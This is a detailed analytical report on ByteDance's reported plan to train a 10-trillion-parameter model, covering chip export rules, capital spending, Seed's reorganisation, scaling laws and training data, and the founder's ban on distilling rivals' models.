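ByteDance's US licences cover far more chips than it has received. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent are each allowed up to 100,000, but most have to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that they have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Kessler had pressed his staff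 to approve H200 sales faster. More licences would do little for ByteDance if it couldn't put the chips somewhere with enough power.

### Renting chips abroad

ByteDance has also been spending billions of dollars to lease data centres abroad, where it could legally use Nvidia's best chips. Zhang and Xing say it used these data centres to train models and to serve customers outside China.

This was legal because US controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence to buy the same chips, just as ByteDance does in Beijing, because since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. BIS restated this on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) linked the announcement to questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained high-end chips through foreign subsidiaries. The law firm Hogan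 Lovells noted that the requirement had stayed in force even though BIS had said a year earlier that it would not enforce the wider regulation containing it. But BIS's guidance (2026) let data centres keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

The rule that BIS released in mid-November was aimed at renting itself. A summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives its two main parts:

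- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- Sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

An American cloud company could therefore still send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, but it would need a licence if that data centre rented a significant amount of computing power to ByteDance. Data centres must also identify who uses their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

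The rule took effect on 19 November. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from China and other "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

If ByteDance is training the model abroad, the rule's effect depends on when the run began and how long it takes. A three-month run that began in early August would have finished before the rule existed, while a six-month run would have had more than two months left. A run that hadn't begun by November might have to move to China.

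Smaller companies were already struggling by the end of November. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without overseas chips, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. ByteDance has more chips to fall back on, but it was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. It had not decided how much, because it was waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule.

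### Chinese chips

According to 邓 and 张's summary of his December talk, Zhu Wenjia said that ByteDance's Seed team had pre-trained Seed-OSS, a family of language models it published in 2025, entirely on Chinese chips. He said Seed would later use such chips for larger models.

Seed-OSS-36B has 36 billion parameters, so a 10-trillion-parameter model would be about 278 times its size. The difference in computation would be smaller because Seed-OSS is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. If the new model had 300 billion active parameters, it would need about eight times as much arithmetic per token. But a dense model has no experts to spread across thousands of chips, so training Seed-OSS didn't test the part of the job that puts the most strain on the connections between chips.

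Zhu also said Chinese chips *will* provide key support for large-scale training. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026) describes Seed-OSS as groundwork for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese processors. If ByteDance had already been pre-training its largest model on Chinese chips, Zhu could have given a much more impressive example than Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model from 2025. The model reported in August is therefore more likely to be running on Nvidia chips, although Zhu may have been keeping the project secret.

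Chinese chips are also slower. 吕 reports that DeepSeek got one operation to run at 425 trillion calculations per second on Huawei's Ascend 950, or about 98.5% of the chip's peak. That would put the peak at about 431 trillion, less than half that of Nvidia's H800. If training used the same share of peak speed on both chips, ByteDance would need about 46,000 Ascend 950s to do the work of 20,000 H800s. This comparison is rough because the two peaks may refer to different number formats.

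The DeepSeek result and 吕's other main example, a new MiniMax model that runs on Huawei and Alibaba chips, both involve answering users' requests. This work is easier to move to new hardware than training is, because a failure interrupts some answers rather than a months-long training run. 吕 cites a forecast by the brokerage Citic Securities that Chinese chips will be able to meet the training needs of more large models in 2027.

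ByteDance may also struggle to buy enough chips. Reuters' sources said it would keep buying from its long-standing suppliers, Huawei and Cambricon, and spend more on its own AI chips, but that Chinese production could not keep up with demand. The November rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC's and Samsung's factories, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding. Other buyers want the same chips, and in November China Mobile invited bids for systems with 52,160 of them.

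Wang (2026) reported in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that ByteDance, Huawei's chip division and others were competing for scarce substrates, the small layered boards in a chip's packaging that connect it to the rest of a computer. Wang added that ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. That is more than the 85 billion yuan it had set aside for all its AI processors in 2026, so the 100 billion may include more than substrates.

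Smaller Chinese chipmakers could make up part of the shortfall. Analysts thought Iluvatar CoreX had the best chance of winning ByteDance's orders, according to *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026). ByteDance is also developing a general-purpose processor (CPU) with the American company Qualcomm. The CPU would work alongside AI chips but not replace them, and was expected in early 2027, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026).

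More chip suppliers would help ByteDance most with serving Doubao's users, since different requests can run on different kinds of chip. A single training run is much harder to split across several kinds, because faster chips have to wait for slower ones and each kind needs its own software. ByteDance could therefore own 60,000 AI chips of six kinds but have fewer than 20,000 that work well together.

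### Capital spending

Three reported figures for ByteDance's capital spending in 2026 differ by a factor of three.

| Reported | Original source | Figure for 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Financial Times | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | preliminary plan |
| 9 May 2026 | South China Morning Post | more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | revised plan |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg | $70 billion | under consideration |

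Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that the 200 billion yuan was an increase of at least 25% over the earlier plan. One of Feng's two sources attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips. Part of the increase therefore paid for higher prices rather than more computing power.

Bloomberg's $70 billion figure, which 邓 and 张 cite, is more than twice the revised plan from the same month. It looks like a larger proposal rather than a broader count that includes, for instance, payments for leased data centres, which are usually operating expenses and not capital spending. 邓 and 张 also say that ByteDance was considering $100 billion for 2027, four times its 2025 spending. That puts 2025 at about $25 billion, not far above the roughly 150 billion yuan ($21.5 billion) that the Financial Times had given, so Bloomberg was probably counting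 much the same things. Nobody has reported that ByteDance approved the $70 billion.

No newer total for ByteDance has appeared. Reuters' sources said in December that AI investment by Chinese cloud companies as a whole was likely to slow, which makes $100 billion in 2027 look less likely. Half of the original 2026 plan was for AI processors, and restrictions on buying Nvidia chips limit how ByteDance can spend that money.

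ByteDance could pay for any of the capital spending plans for 2026, though the largest would be a strain. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that revenue rose by around 30% in the first half of 2026 while net profit fell slightly, to $20 billion. At that rate ByteDance would earn about $40 billion in the year, enough to cover $30 billion of capital spending but not $70 billion, for which it would probably need savings or loans.

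Most of the money comes from ByteDance's older businesses. Its cloud division, Volcano Engine, had revenue of about 15 billion yuan in 2025 and a target of more than 40 billion for 2026, according to 陈 and 高. Even that target is only a fifth of the revised capital budget. ByteDance is not publicly traded, and one of its investors told the Financial Times that this leaves it freer than Alibaba or Tencent to make large, long-term investments.

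The reported model would take up a small part of this budget. Zhang and Xing put the price of an H200 at about $20,000, so 20,000 of them would cost $400 million, or 1.3% of $30 billion, and 57,000 would cost $1.14 billion, or 3.8%. Servers, networks and buildings could double these amounts, and trials and failed runs would add more, but ByteDance could still pay for all of it. It could also use the chips for other work afterwards.

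### Large reserves and scarce chips

陈 and 高 wrote in August that ByteDance had the largest computing reserves, the most chips and the highest capital spending of any Chinese company. In a November commentary on Zeng Yan that also cited LatePost, 钛媒体 said ByteDance's reserves could no longer easily support many projects at once. Zhu said in December that Seed did not have enough resources, so it had to use them more efficiently.

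ByteDance can have more chips than any other company in China and still have too few for everything it wants to do. Running the Doubao models for users takes chips that Seed could otherwise use for research. More than half of the Doubao models' tokens come from the image and video models, and ByteDance would not want to cut back sales of those. Zhu was also comparing Seed with OpenAI and Anthropic, not with other Chinese companies. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together expected to spend more than $300 billion on data centres in 2025, about 14 times ByteDance's total.

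The change between August and November may also be smaller than it looks. LatePost reported in August that ByteDance's leadership wanted to stop duplicate projects, which suggests that chips were already tight. The November rule on renting came out only three days before the commentary, so it can't have been the main cause.

None of these accounts gives a number of chips, but ByteDance has already used more than 10,000 on a single run. It could probably find 20,000 for one very large model if it cut back other work. It would need about 57,000 of the same kind to train on as much data as the leading American laboratories reportedly use, and that many would be much harder to find.

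### The reorganisation of Seed

ByteDance has traditionally had several teams work on the same problem and backed whichever did best, a practice known in Chinese business as "horse racing". It released 13 apps in its first year. In 2016 it launched three competing short-video apps, including Douyin.

Seed had grown in a similar way. It had separate data and post-training teams for text, code, vision and reasoning, according to 钛媒体. This helped Seed catch up quickly in each area, but the teams increasingly duplicated each other's work.

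The four departments that Seed created in August cut across these areas. TechNode gives their English names as Pretrain Data, Horizon RL (for reinforcement learning), Product Posttrain-Work and Product Posttrain-Chat. All four heads report directly to Wu Yonghui. The internal announcement, as 钛媒体 quoted it, referred to merging similar work and reducing overlap.

A single data department makes particular sense if ByteDance wants one model for text, code, images and speech, as 钛媒体 reported. Teams building separate models can each choose their own data, but for a shared model someone has to decide how much of each kind to use and at what stage of training, because more images leave less room for code. The reorganisation also moved the team working on image-understanding models into the language-model organisation, where it became a data sub-department.

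Other companies have taken similar steps. Tencent merged its multimodal department into its language-model department in July, and Alibaba has built image understanding into its main models since Qwen3.5. These changes mostly concern models that can interpret images. A model that also generates them is harder to build because the two tasks need different data and training objectives. Adding parameters would not necessarily help, and a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team told TMTPost that nobody yet had a very effective way of combining the two tasks.

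Ending the internal competition frees chips and people for the large model, but Seed will have less to fall back on if it puts most of its resources into one model and chooses the wrong design or data. When several teams try different designs, one may succeed where the others fail. Seed has kept some exploratory work separate. Zhu said that Seed Edge, a long-term research group it set up in early 2025, has no performance reviews.

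ByteDance has also focused on coding, where Seed had fallen behind Moonshot and Zhipu. Zhang Yiming personally recruited Guo Daya, a leading researcher at DeepSeek, and ByteDance put him in charge of all of Seed's coding research.

### Departures

The best-known departure is Zhou Chang, who led Seed's work on image and video generation. ByteDance had hired him from Alibaba on a salary of more than 10 million yuan a year, and he brought about a dozen former colleagues with him. He lost the image-understanding team he had started with at Seed in the August reorganisation. 钛媒体 reported in November that he had left, after at least two earlier rumours that he would. Zeng Yan had already taken over a growing part of his work.

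钛媒体 presented this as a victory for ByteDance's home-grown staff over outsiders. That fits Zhou and Zeng, but not Seed as a whole. Wu came from Google and gained four departments in the reorganisation, and Guo came from DeepSeek.

凤凰网科技 reported in 2026 that Huang Wenhao, who led evaluation of Seed's models, has also left and may start his own company. Yang Jianchao, who ran visual generation before Zhou, left in July 2025. Huang's departure may matter more to the reported model than the other two departures, because Seed needs reliable tests to decide whether a larger model is worth the extra chips. Neither of the project's reported leaders, Xiang Liang and Shen Ke, is known to have left.

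## Whether a larger model would be a more capable one

ByteDance's case for a much larger model rests on four claims: Seed's language models trail the best, large models learn rare things that small ones miss, ByteDance can find enough good data to train one, and the same approach has already worked for video. A larger model would very probably know more, but it is less clear that it would be better at programming and long tasks, where Seed's models trail most.

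### How far Seed's language models trail

ByteDance held a company-wide meeting on 6 August, the day LatePost published its story. According to TMTPost (钛媒体), chief executive Liang Rubo told staff that the gap between ByteDance's language models and the leading foreign ones had widened somewhat. He had little reason to make the company look worse than it was, so his assessment is better evidence than most rankings.

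The same commentary ranked Seed 2.1 Pro 21st on a global leaderboard it did not name, with Kimi K3 second and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fourth. That would leave only two of the top four places for all the American companies, so the list may cover one kind of task rather than general ability. The rank also doesn't show how far behind the leaders Seed 2.1 Pro scored, since a few points can separate twenty models.

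According to 陈 and 高, Seed 2.0 won praise inside ByteDance for handling the rush of consumers over the Chinese New Year. But Anthropic's Opus models were winning over programmers and businesses at the time, and Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were also clearly better at coding. Zhipu's annualised revenue has since passed $1 billion and Moonshot's $300 million, largely because of coding. In November, 钛媒体 still described Seed as well behind both companies in coding and agents.

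ByteDance's own sales figures are harder to interpret. Daily use of the Doubao models rose from 120 trillion tokens in March to 180 trillion in June, well short of the planned 250 to 300 trillion. However, 陈 and 高 attribute the slowdown mainly to weaker growth in short dramas, whose makers use the video model, and to the economy.

Seed has misjudged its position before. In the podcast *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, the former ByteDance researcher Zhang Chi said the team had thought it was level with OpenAI's GPT-4o "by their own standard". The success of DeepSeek's reasoning model in early 2025 showed that it was not. For the same reason, if a 10-trillion-parameter model did well on an internal test, the result would need outside confirmation.

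Seed's models may trail for reasons other than size. Zhu Wenjia listed some in his December talk, according to the text that 王 published. He said the leading American laboratories had bet by late 2024 on test-time compute, letting a model reason for longer before it answers. They also get more valuable data from their users and know more about making synthetic data. A larger model would not directly fix any of these problems. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5, which beat Seed 2.0 at coding, from Kimi K2 and improved it without increasing its size, as both models have 1 trillion parameters.

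### Rare signals

Zhu argued that a larger base model learns better and can pick up the "sparse, high-value signals" in its training data. He said small models may do well on everyday tasks but have a low ceiling on "long-tail" ones, meaning the many kinds of task that each come up rarely.

A larger model could plausibly be more capable because it has room to learn rarer patterns. Common patterns contribute most to the average loss, so a small model uses up its capacity on grammar, common facts and standard code. A larger one has capacity left for an obscure programming library or an unusual step in a proof.

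A small change in average loss can matter a great deal. Suppose a larger model lowers the average loss per token by 0.0084. If the gain were spread evenly, the model would give each correct token a probability less than 1% higher than before, which nobody would notice. But the same average gain could come entirely from one token in 500, where the probability of the right answer rose from 1% to 67%. For a user who needed one of those answers, the larger model would be much better.

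There is good evidence that larger models store more facts. In Li's knowledge test, total size accounted for 67% of the variation among mixture-of-experts models. But a fact also has to appear often enough in the training data. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. Extra parameters alone may therefore not capture a rare signal. Developers can use synthetic data to help with this, by rewriting a rare document in many ways so that its content appears more often in training.

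Zhu also expects stronger "emergence", the sudden appearance of abilities that smaller models lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such jumps come from how researchers score the test. If a task has ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. A test that counts only finished tasks can therefore show a sudden jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly.

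This partly supports ByteDance, because customers also pay for finished tasks. It also means that better data, more reinforcement learning, or anything else that makes each step more reliable could produce the leap.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

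L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

Adding parameters therefore reduces only the second term. The table shows the formula's results for Kimi K3's size and the two sizes reported for ByteDance's model.

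| Parameters | Predicted loss with 50 trillion tokens | With 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | 1.774 | 1.754 |
| 5 trillion | 1.770 | 1.750 |
| 10 trillion | 1.765 | 1.746 |
| unlimited | 1.750 | 1.731 |

With 50 trillion training tokens, increasing a model from 2.8 to 10 trillion parameters lowers its loss by about 0.008. Keeping it at 2.8 trillion parameters and using four times as much data lowers the loss by about 0.019. Even an infinitely large model trained on 50 trillion tokens would only match a 5-trillion-parameter model trained on 200 trillion. 钛媒体 similarly wrote that without more and better data, extra parameters only relearn what the model has already learned.

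The exact numbers are unreliable. The largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, and the table extends it to models several hundred times larger. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) also found errors in the original fit. With its corrected values, the increases in size and data would each lower the loss by about 0.008, so data would matter no more than size.

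DeepMind tested its result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam of school and professional subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters would be trained on 200 trillion tokens, the amount the leading American laboratories reportedly use.

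### Scaling a mixture of experts

The Chinchilla formula describes dense models, whereas ByteDance's model would almost certainly be a mixture of experts. If only active parameters counted, increasing them from Kimi K3's 104 billion to 300 billion would lower the predicted loss by 0.022, slightly more than the reduction from quadrupling the data. If all parameters counted equally, the reduction would be 0.008, as shown in the table. The actual reduction would probably be between these two figures.

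Moonshot studied part of this question for Kimi K2 by adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, which lowered the loss. To reach a given loss, a model with 48 experts for each active one needed 1.69 times less computation than a model with 8, and 1.15 times less than a model with 32. Adding inactive parameters therefore helps, but by less each time. Kimi K3 already has 56 experts for each active one, so ByteDance may gain little from simply adding more experts of the same size.

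Lower loss doesn't always mean better reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained families of models with different numbers of total and active parameters. As total parameters grew, scores on tests of memorised knowledge kept improving, but scores on mathematical reasoning levelled off and sometimes fell, even though training loss was still going down. Reasoning depended more on the active parameters and on having enough training tokens for each parameter. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at test time didn't change the pattern.

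The models studied were far smaller than 10 trillion parameters, so reasoning could stop improving at a different level in ByteDance's model. But if the pattern holds, a very large model with a small share of its parameters active and too little training data would be excellent at recalling facts but mediocre at programming.

### Two hundred trillion tokens

Kimi K2 is a more recent guide to how much data such a model needs. Moonshot trained its 1 trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. At that ratio, a 5-trillion-parameter model would need about 78 trillion tokens and a 10-trillion-parameter model about 155 trillion.

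No one outside ByteDance knows how much data Seed has. Zhu said only that the 200 trillion tokens attributed to the leading laboratories were several times what Chinese companies use, and that "perhaps" at least half of the 200 trillion were synthetic. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026) left out the "perhaps" in its summary of the talk.

In November, according to 杨, Zhang Yiming described a gap of several orders of magnitude. If the estimate of 200 trillion tokens is right, that would mean Seed had 2 trillion or fewer. ByteDance's Seed-OSS used 12 trillion in 2025, so Zhu's "several times" is much more believable. Zhang may have been speaking loosely or about one type of data, or the phrase may have changed in translation.

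ByteDance can't close the gap by collecting more web pages. Epoch AI estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, and that developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Every competitor can also use much of this text.

ByteDance has responded by buying more data. Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reported that over about a year and a half, the company had moved from relying on its own apps and in-house labelling to paying outside suppliers high prices for data. In August, ByteDance made "AI data and security" a top-level department, alongside Seed and Douyin, and put it under Wang Yinglei, who had run TikTok's live-streaming business. His predecessor, Fu Yue, left to start a company. The new department finds and buys data for the whole group, while Seed's own pre-training data department decides what goes into the models.

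ByteDance is short of training data even though it owns TikTok and Toutiao. Those apps mostly produce short videos and records of what people watch, which are good for recommending the next video but less useful for teaching a model law or chemistry. 杨 adds that ByteDance has plenty of Chinese material but has trouble getting high-quality text in other languages, partly because of copyright.

The other source is synthetic data. Zhu thought only about a tenth of it might be usable, so 100 trillion usable tokens would require generating 1,000 trillion. 邓 and 张 summarised the 1,000 trillion tokens as "inference resources". The published text refers to the total amount generated, which makes more sense because laboratories count text in tokens and computing resources in chips or operations.

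A thousand trillion tokens is less than six days of the Doubao models' traffic in June. That comparison overstates how much text ByteDance could generate, because most of the traffic was probably text the models read rather than wrote, and more than half came from image and video models. If one token in ten was newly written text, generating a thousand trillion tokens would take about 56 days of ByteDance's entire capacity. This would be expensive, but a company of its size could spread it over a year.

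Quality may be the bigger problem. A weak model produces weak training data, and Seed's language models are not the best available. Seed has ruled out using answers from a stronger rival. It can still automatically check code by running it and mathematical answers by comparing them with known ones, so a model can produce code and mathematics better than its own average attempt. Checking is much harder for history, law or good writing. Synthetic data may therefore help most with coding, where Seed is weak, and least with the broad general knowledge that extra parameters are best at storing.

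Repeating data is cheaper than obtaining new text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, but further passes helped less and less. If Seed had 40 trillion good tokens, four passes could be almost as useful as 160 trillion new tokens, which is about what a 10-trillion-parameter model would use at Kimi K2's ratio of training tokens to parameters. But very large models memorise text more easily, so they may gain less from each repeat than the smaller models in that study.

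Zhu said that Seed had put a lot of work into building its own data pipelines and buying data legally, but he did not say how much data it had in total or claim to have solved the problem. Data supply is the weakest part of the public case for a 10-trillion-parameter model. A 5-trillion-parameter model would be a safer choice because it would need half as much data.

### Small models that caught up and large ones that disappointed

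Some of the best evidence against relying on size comes from ByteDance itself. In 2025, Seed released Ouro, a family of four small models that run the same layers several times on each token. Zhu said the idea was to save memory by using each parameter more than once. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched other companies' models with up to 12 billion on many tests. The Ouro models were better at combining facts than ordinary models of their size, though they did not store more knowledge.

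Ouro therefore fits the same pattern as K2-Horizon, the 375-billion-parameter model that did well at coding and badly on factual questions. Developers can often replace parameters with extra computation when a task requires reasoning, but not when it requires recalling facts. Looping is also slower, since running the layers four times takes about four times as much arithmetic.

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet, and charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On a difficult mathematics exam, however, it scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 87.3%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within months.

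GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product, but it is weak evidence against large models in general. OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length, and a large base model may benefit more from such training than a small one. Zhu assumes this when he says that a larger model has a stronger ability to learn. ByteDance's model would certainly get reinforcement learning after pre-training, so GPT-4.5 resembles only what Seed would have before that step.

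Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, announced in April 2025, is a closer match in active parameters. It had nearly 2 trillion parameters in total and 288 billion active, about as many active as a 10-trillion-parameter model would have if it used 3% at a time. Although Meta had money, chips and experienced staff, the Wall Street Journal reported a month later that it had delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release.

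Kimi K3 is the strongest recent example in ByteDance's favour, since it was unusually large and capable for a Chinese model. But Moonshot also improved the design and training methods, and it has not published a test that separates the effect of those improvements from the effect of size.

### Seedance as a precedent

Many people at ByteDance believe in scale because of the company's video model, Seedance 2.0. It was the first video generator built entirely as a mixture of experts, according to 陈 and 高. Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026) describes praise for the model's lifelike, cinematic output and a rise in Chinese demand for AI-generated short dramas. 钛媒体 put Seedance's annualised revenue at $2 billion in August. One person at ByteDance told LatePost that Seedance proved users would naturally move to the most capable product.

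The model's success doesn't prove that size made the difference. Seed chose 200 billion parameters over 100 billion, but nobody has reported that it trained the smaller version for comparison. 字母AI credits much of the success to the decision to generate picture and sound together in one network so that they match. The team also spent almost a year improving its pre-training. Any of these three changes could have produced most of the gain.

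ByteDance's image model from the same month, Seedream 5.0 Lite, is slightly better evidence. According to 字母AI, the company called it "a relatively small model" and thought its realism and structural stability could improve. That would fit the idea that size helps, but the two models do different jobs and had different people in charge.

Video also differs from language in ways that make the precedent less useful:

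- ByteDance runs two of the world's largest video apps, so it probably has an advantage in video data that it lacks in text.
- A viewer can judge a clip in seconds and forgive small faults. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and an agent's early mistake can spoil hours of work.
- Seedance's competitors had largely stopped enlarging their models. In language, xAI, Moonshot and Alibaba are all building bigger ones.

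The last difference may matter most. Seedance gained its lead by doing something other companies thought was pointless. With language models, ByteDance would have to do what its competitors do, but better or on a larger scale.

A former member of Seed was more optimistic, telling LatePost that ByteDance's culture might not suit innovation but was very good for solving well-defined problems. Scaling up a known design is closer to that kind of problem than inventing a new design is, and ByteDance has the engineers to do it, but finding 150 trillion good tokens is a less well-defined problem.

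### "Like a gamble" and the 2029 forecast

A person close to Seed told LatePost that the plan was "like a gamble." ByteDance could use a scaling law to predict the finished model's loss fairly accurately from smaller trials, but it would still be gambling on whether a lower loss would make the model good enough at paid work to justify the cost, and on how far competitors get in the meantime.

If the model disappointed, ByteDance could still use it to train smaller ones, keep the data it had collected and apply what its engineers had learned to the next run. But it would lose many months to a failed run, and Zhu acknowledged in December that ByteDance could suffer heavily if it developed its own technology and fell behind.

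At the July meeting, Zhang Yiming told Seed that training large models was hard, that the team should not be too anxious, and that he could accept being behind for a time. In November he estimated that catching up would take until "2029 or 2030 at the earliest".

Bloomberg seems to have reported the forecast first, citing people familiar with the meeting. 杨 relayed its report at 12:22 on 12 November. Less than three hours later, Yicai's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026) carried a version from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. That version, *张一鸣谈字节AI* (范, 2026), attributes the information to several informed people and does not mention Bloomberg. The Paper may have confirmed the remarks independently. Its wording on data is milder, with Zhang saying only that Seed's datasets were still too small and that this was the problem that most needed attention.

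All the versions agree on the date, so Zhang very probably said it, but what he meant by it is less certain. STAR Market Daily's *张一鸣的“差距说”，到底差在哪里？* (2026) read the remarks as a management tactic, meant to keep up morale by saying that ByteDance could compete and to lower short-term expectations by naming a distant year. A founder who wants researchers to take risks has a reason to give them plenty of time.

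Even so, the forecast fits what the scaling laws suggest. Zhang named data as the main obstacle. If he had thought it was parameters, a model several times larger than Kimi K3 should have led him to forecast a date much earlier than 2029. ByteDance can quickly decide to enlarge a model, but buying, generating and filtering 100 trillion more good tokens could take years, and the leading laboratories will be adding to their data as well.

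## The instruction not to learn from rivals' models

At a meeting of the whole Seed division in July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil rivals' models, even if this left the company behind its Chinese competitors for a time. Distillation, which involves collecting answers from stronger models to train on, would be a quick way for ByteDance to get better training data. Zhang was speaking about Seed's work in general, and no report quotes him applying the instruction to the 10-trillion-parameter model.

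### What Zhang told Seed

The Information first reported the story in *ByteDance’s Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*. Its sources were two employees, according to a Chinese summary, DoNews' *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (2026). Zhang, who had rarely spoken at Seed's meetings, spoke at this one after other executives had explained why the company would not use distillation to get ahead. He said ByteDance "should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals", but did not specify the goals.

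陈 and 高 reported a more technical reason from the same meeting, which Zhang held jointly with Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Zhang said distillation can improve a model quickly but amounts to copying abilities that Anthropic's Claude already has, so a company that works this way can keep getting closer to Claude but will struggle to overtake it.

*张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (罗, 2026) gives a similar account from a ByteDance insider, in which Zhang asked for patience and told Seed not to use other people's output to gain a temporary place in the rankings. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* relays almost the same words from The Paper, which also cited people inside the company. The similarity suggests that both outlets got the wording from one source, possibly someone ByteDance had allowed to talk. Zhu Wenjia, a senior figure at Seed, publicly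 confirmed and defended the decision itself in December.

The scope of the rule is less certain. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) noted that the original report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. The fullest account is an article by the journalist 骆轶航 (Luo Yihang) of the Chinese outlet 硅星人. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarised it in English. Luo's sources, also anonymous, said researchers may distil ByteDance's own models but may not use a competitor's model as a teacher, whether it is closed or open-weight. After the July meeting, Seed introduced a more explicit policy that covers Moonshot's Kimi K3.

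### The link to the large model

Several outlets connected the instruction to the 10-trillion-parameter model, probably because both stories came out in the same week. The Next Web wrote that the instruction sat "behind the effort". The headline of 雷峰网's *赌注十万亿* (2026) linked the "ten trillion bet" with the refusal to distil, and 钛媒体 presented the model as ByteDance's alternative to distillation. 智东西 reported the two stories side by side without linking them.

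陈 and 高 had their own sources for both stories. They included the remarks on distillation in what Zhang told Seed's staff, but described the plan for a very large model separately and did not quote him on its size.

The instruction is consistent with the decision to build a larger model. If Seed gives up learning from rivals' models, it has more reason to try other ways of catching up, and Yicai Global wrote in December that independent development means continuing to build larger models. The instruction presumably covers the reported 10-trillion-parameter model, because it covers whatever Seed trains.

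It would still be inaccurate to say that ByteDance is building the model "without copying Western labs", because the rule also forbids distilling Chinese rivals' models, and it restricts the use of any rival's model output but not of its ideas. The instruction also doesn't prove that staff followed it.

### The 2023 rule and the later debates

In 2023, some ByteDance engineers used text from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a small model, according to Luo. That April, the company introduced checks on the use of GPT, and the model team then banned GPT-generated material from its training data. ByteDance later sampled its own models' answers and tested how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to find out whether the people it paid to write training examples had secretly used GPT.

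The Verge gave a less flattering account in December 2023, based on leaked internal documents. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*, ByteDance had used OpenAI's technology at nearly every stage of developing its own model, including training, and employees had discussed how to hide the evidence. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's access. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reported that ByteDance rejected the accusation and pointed to the safeguards it had introduced in April.

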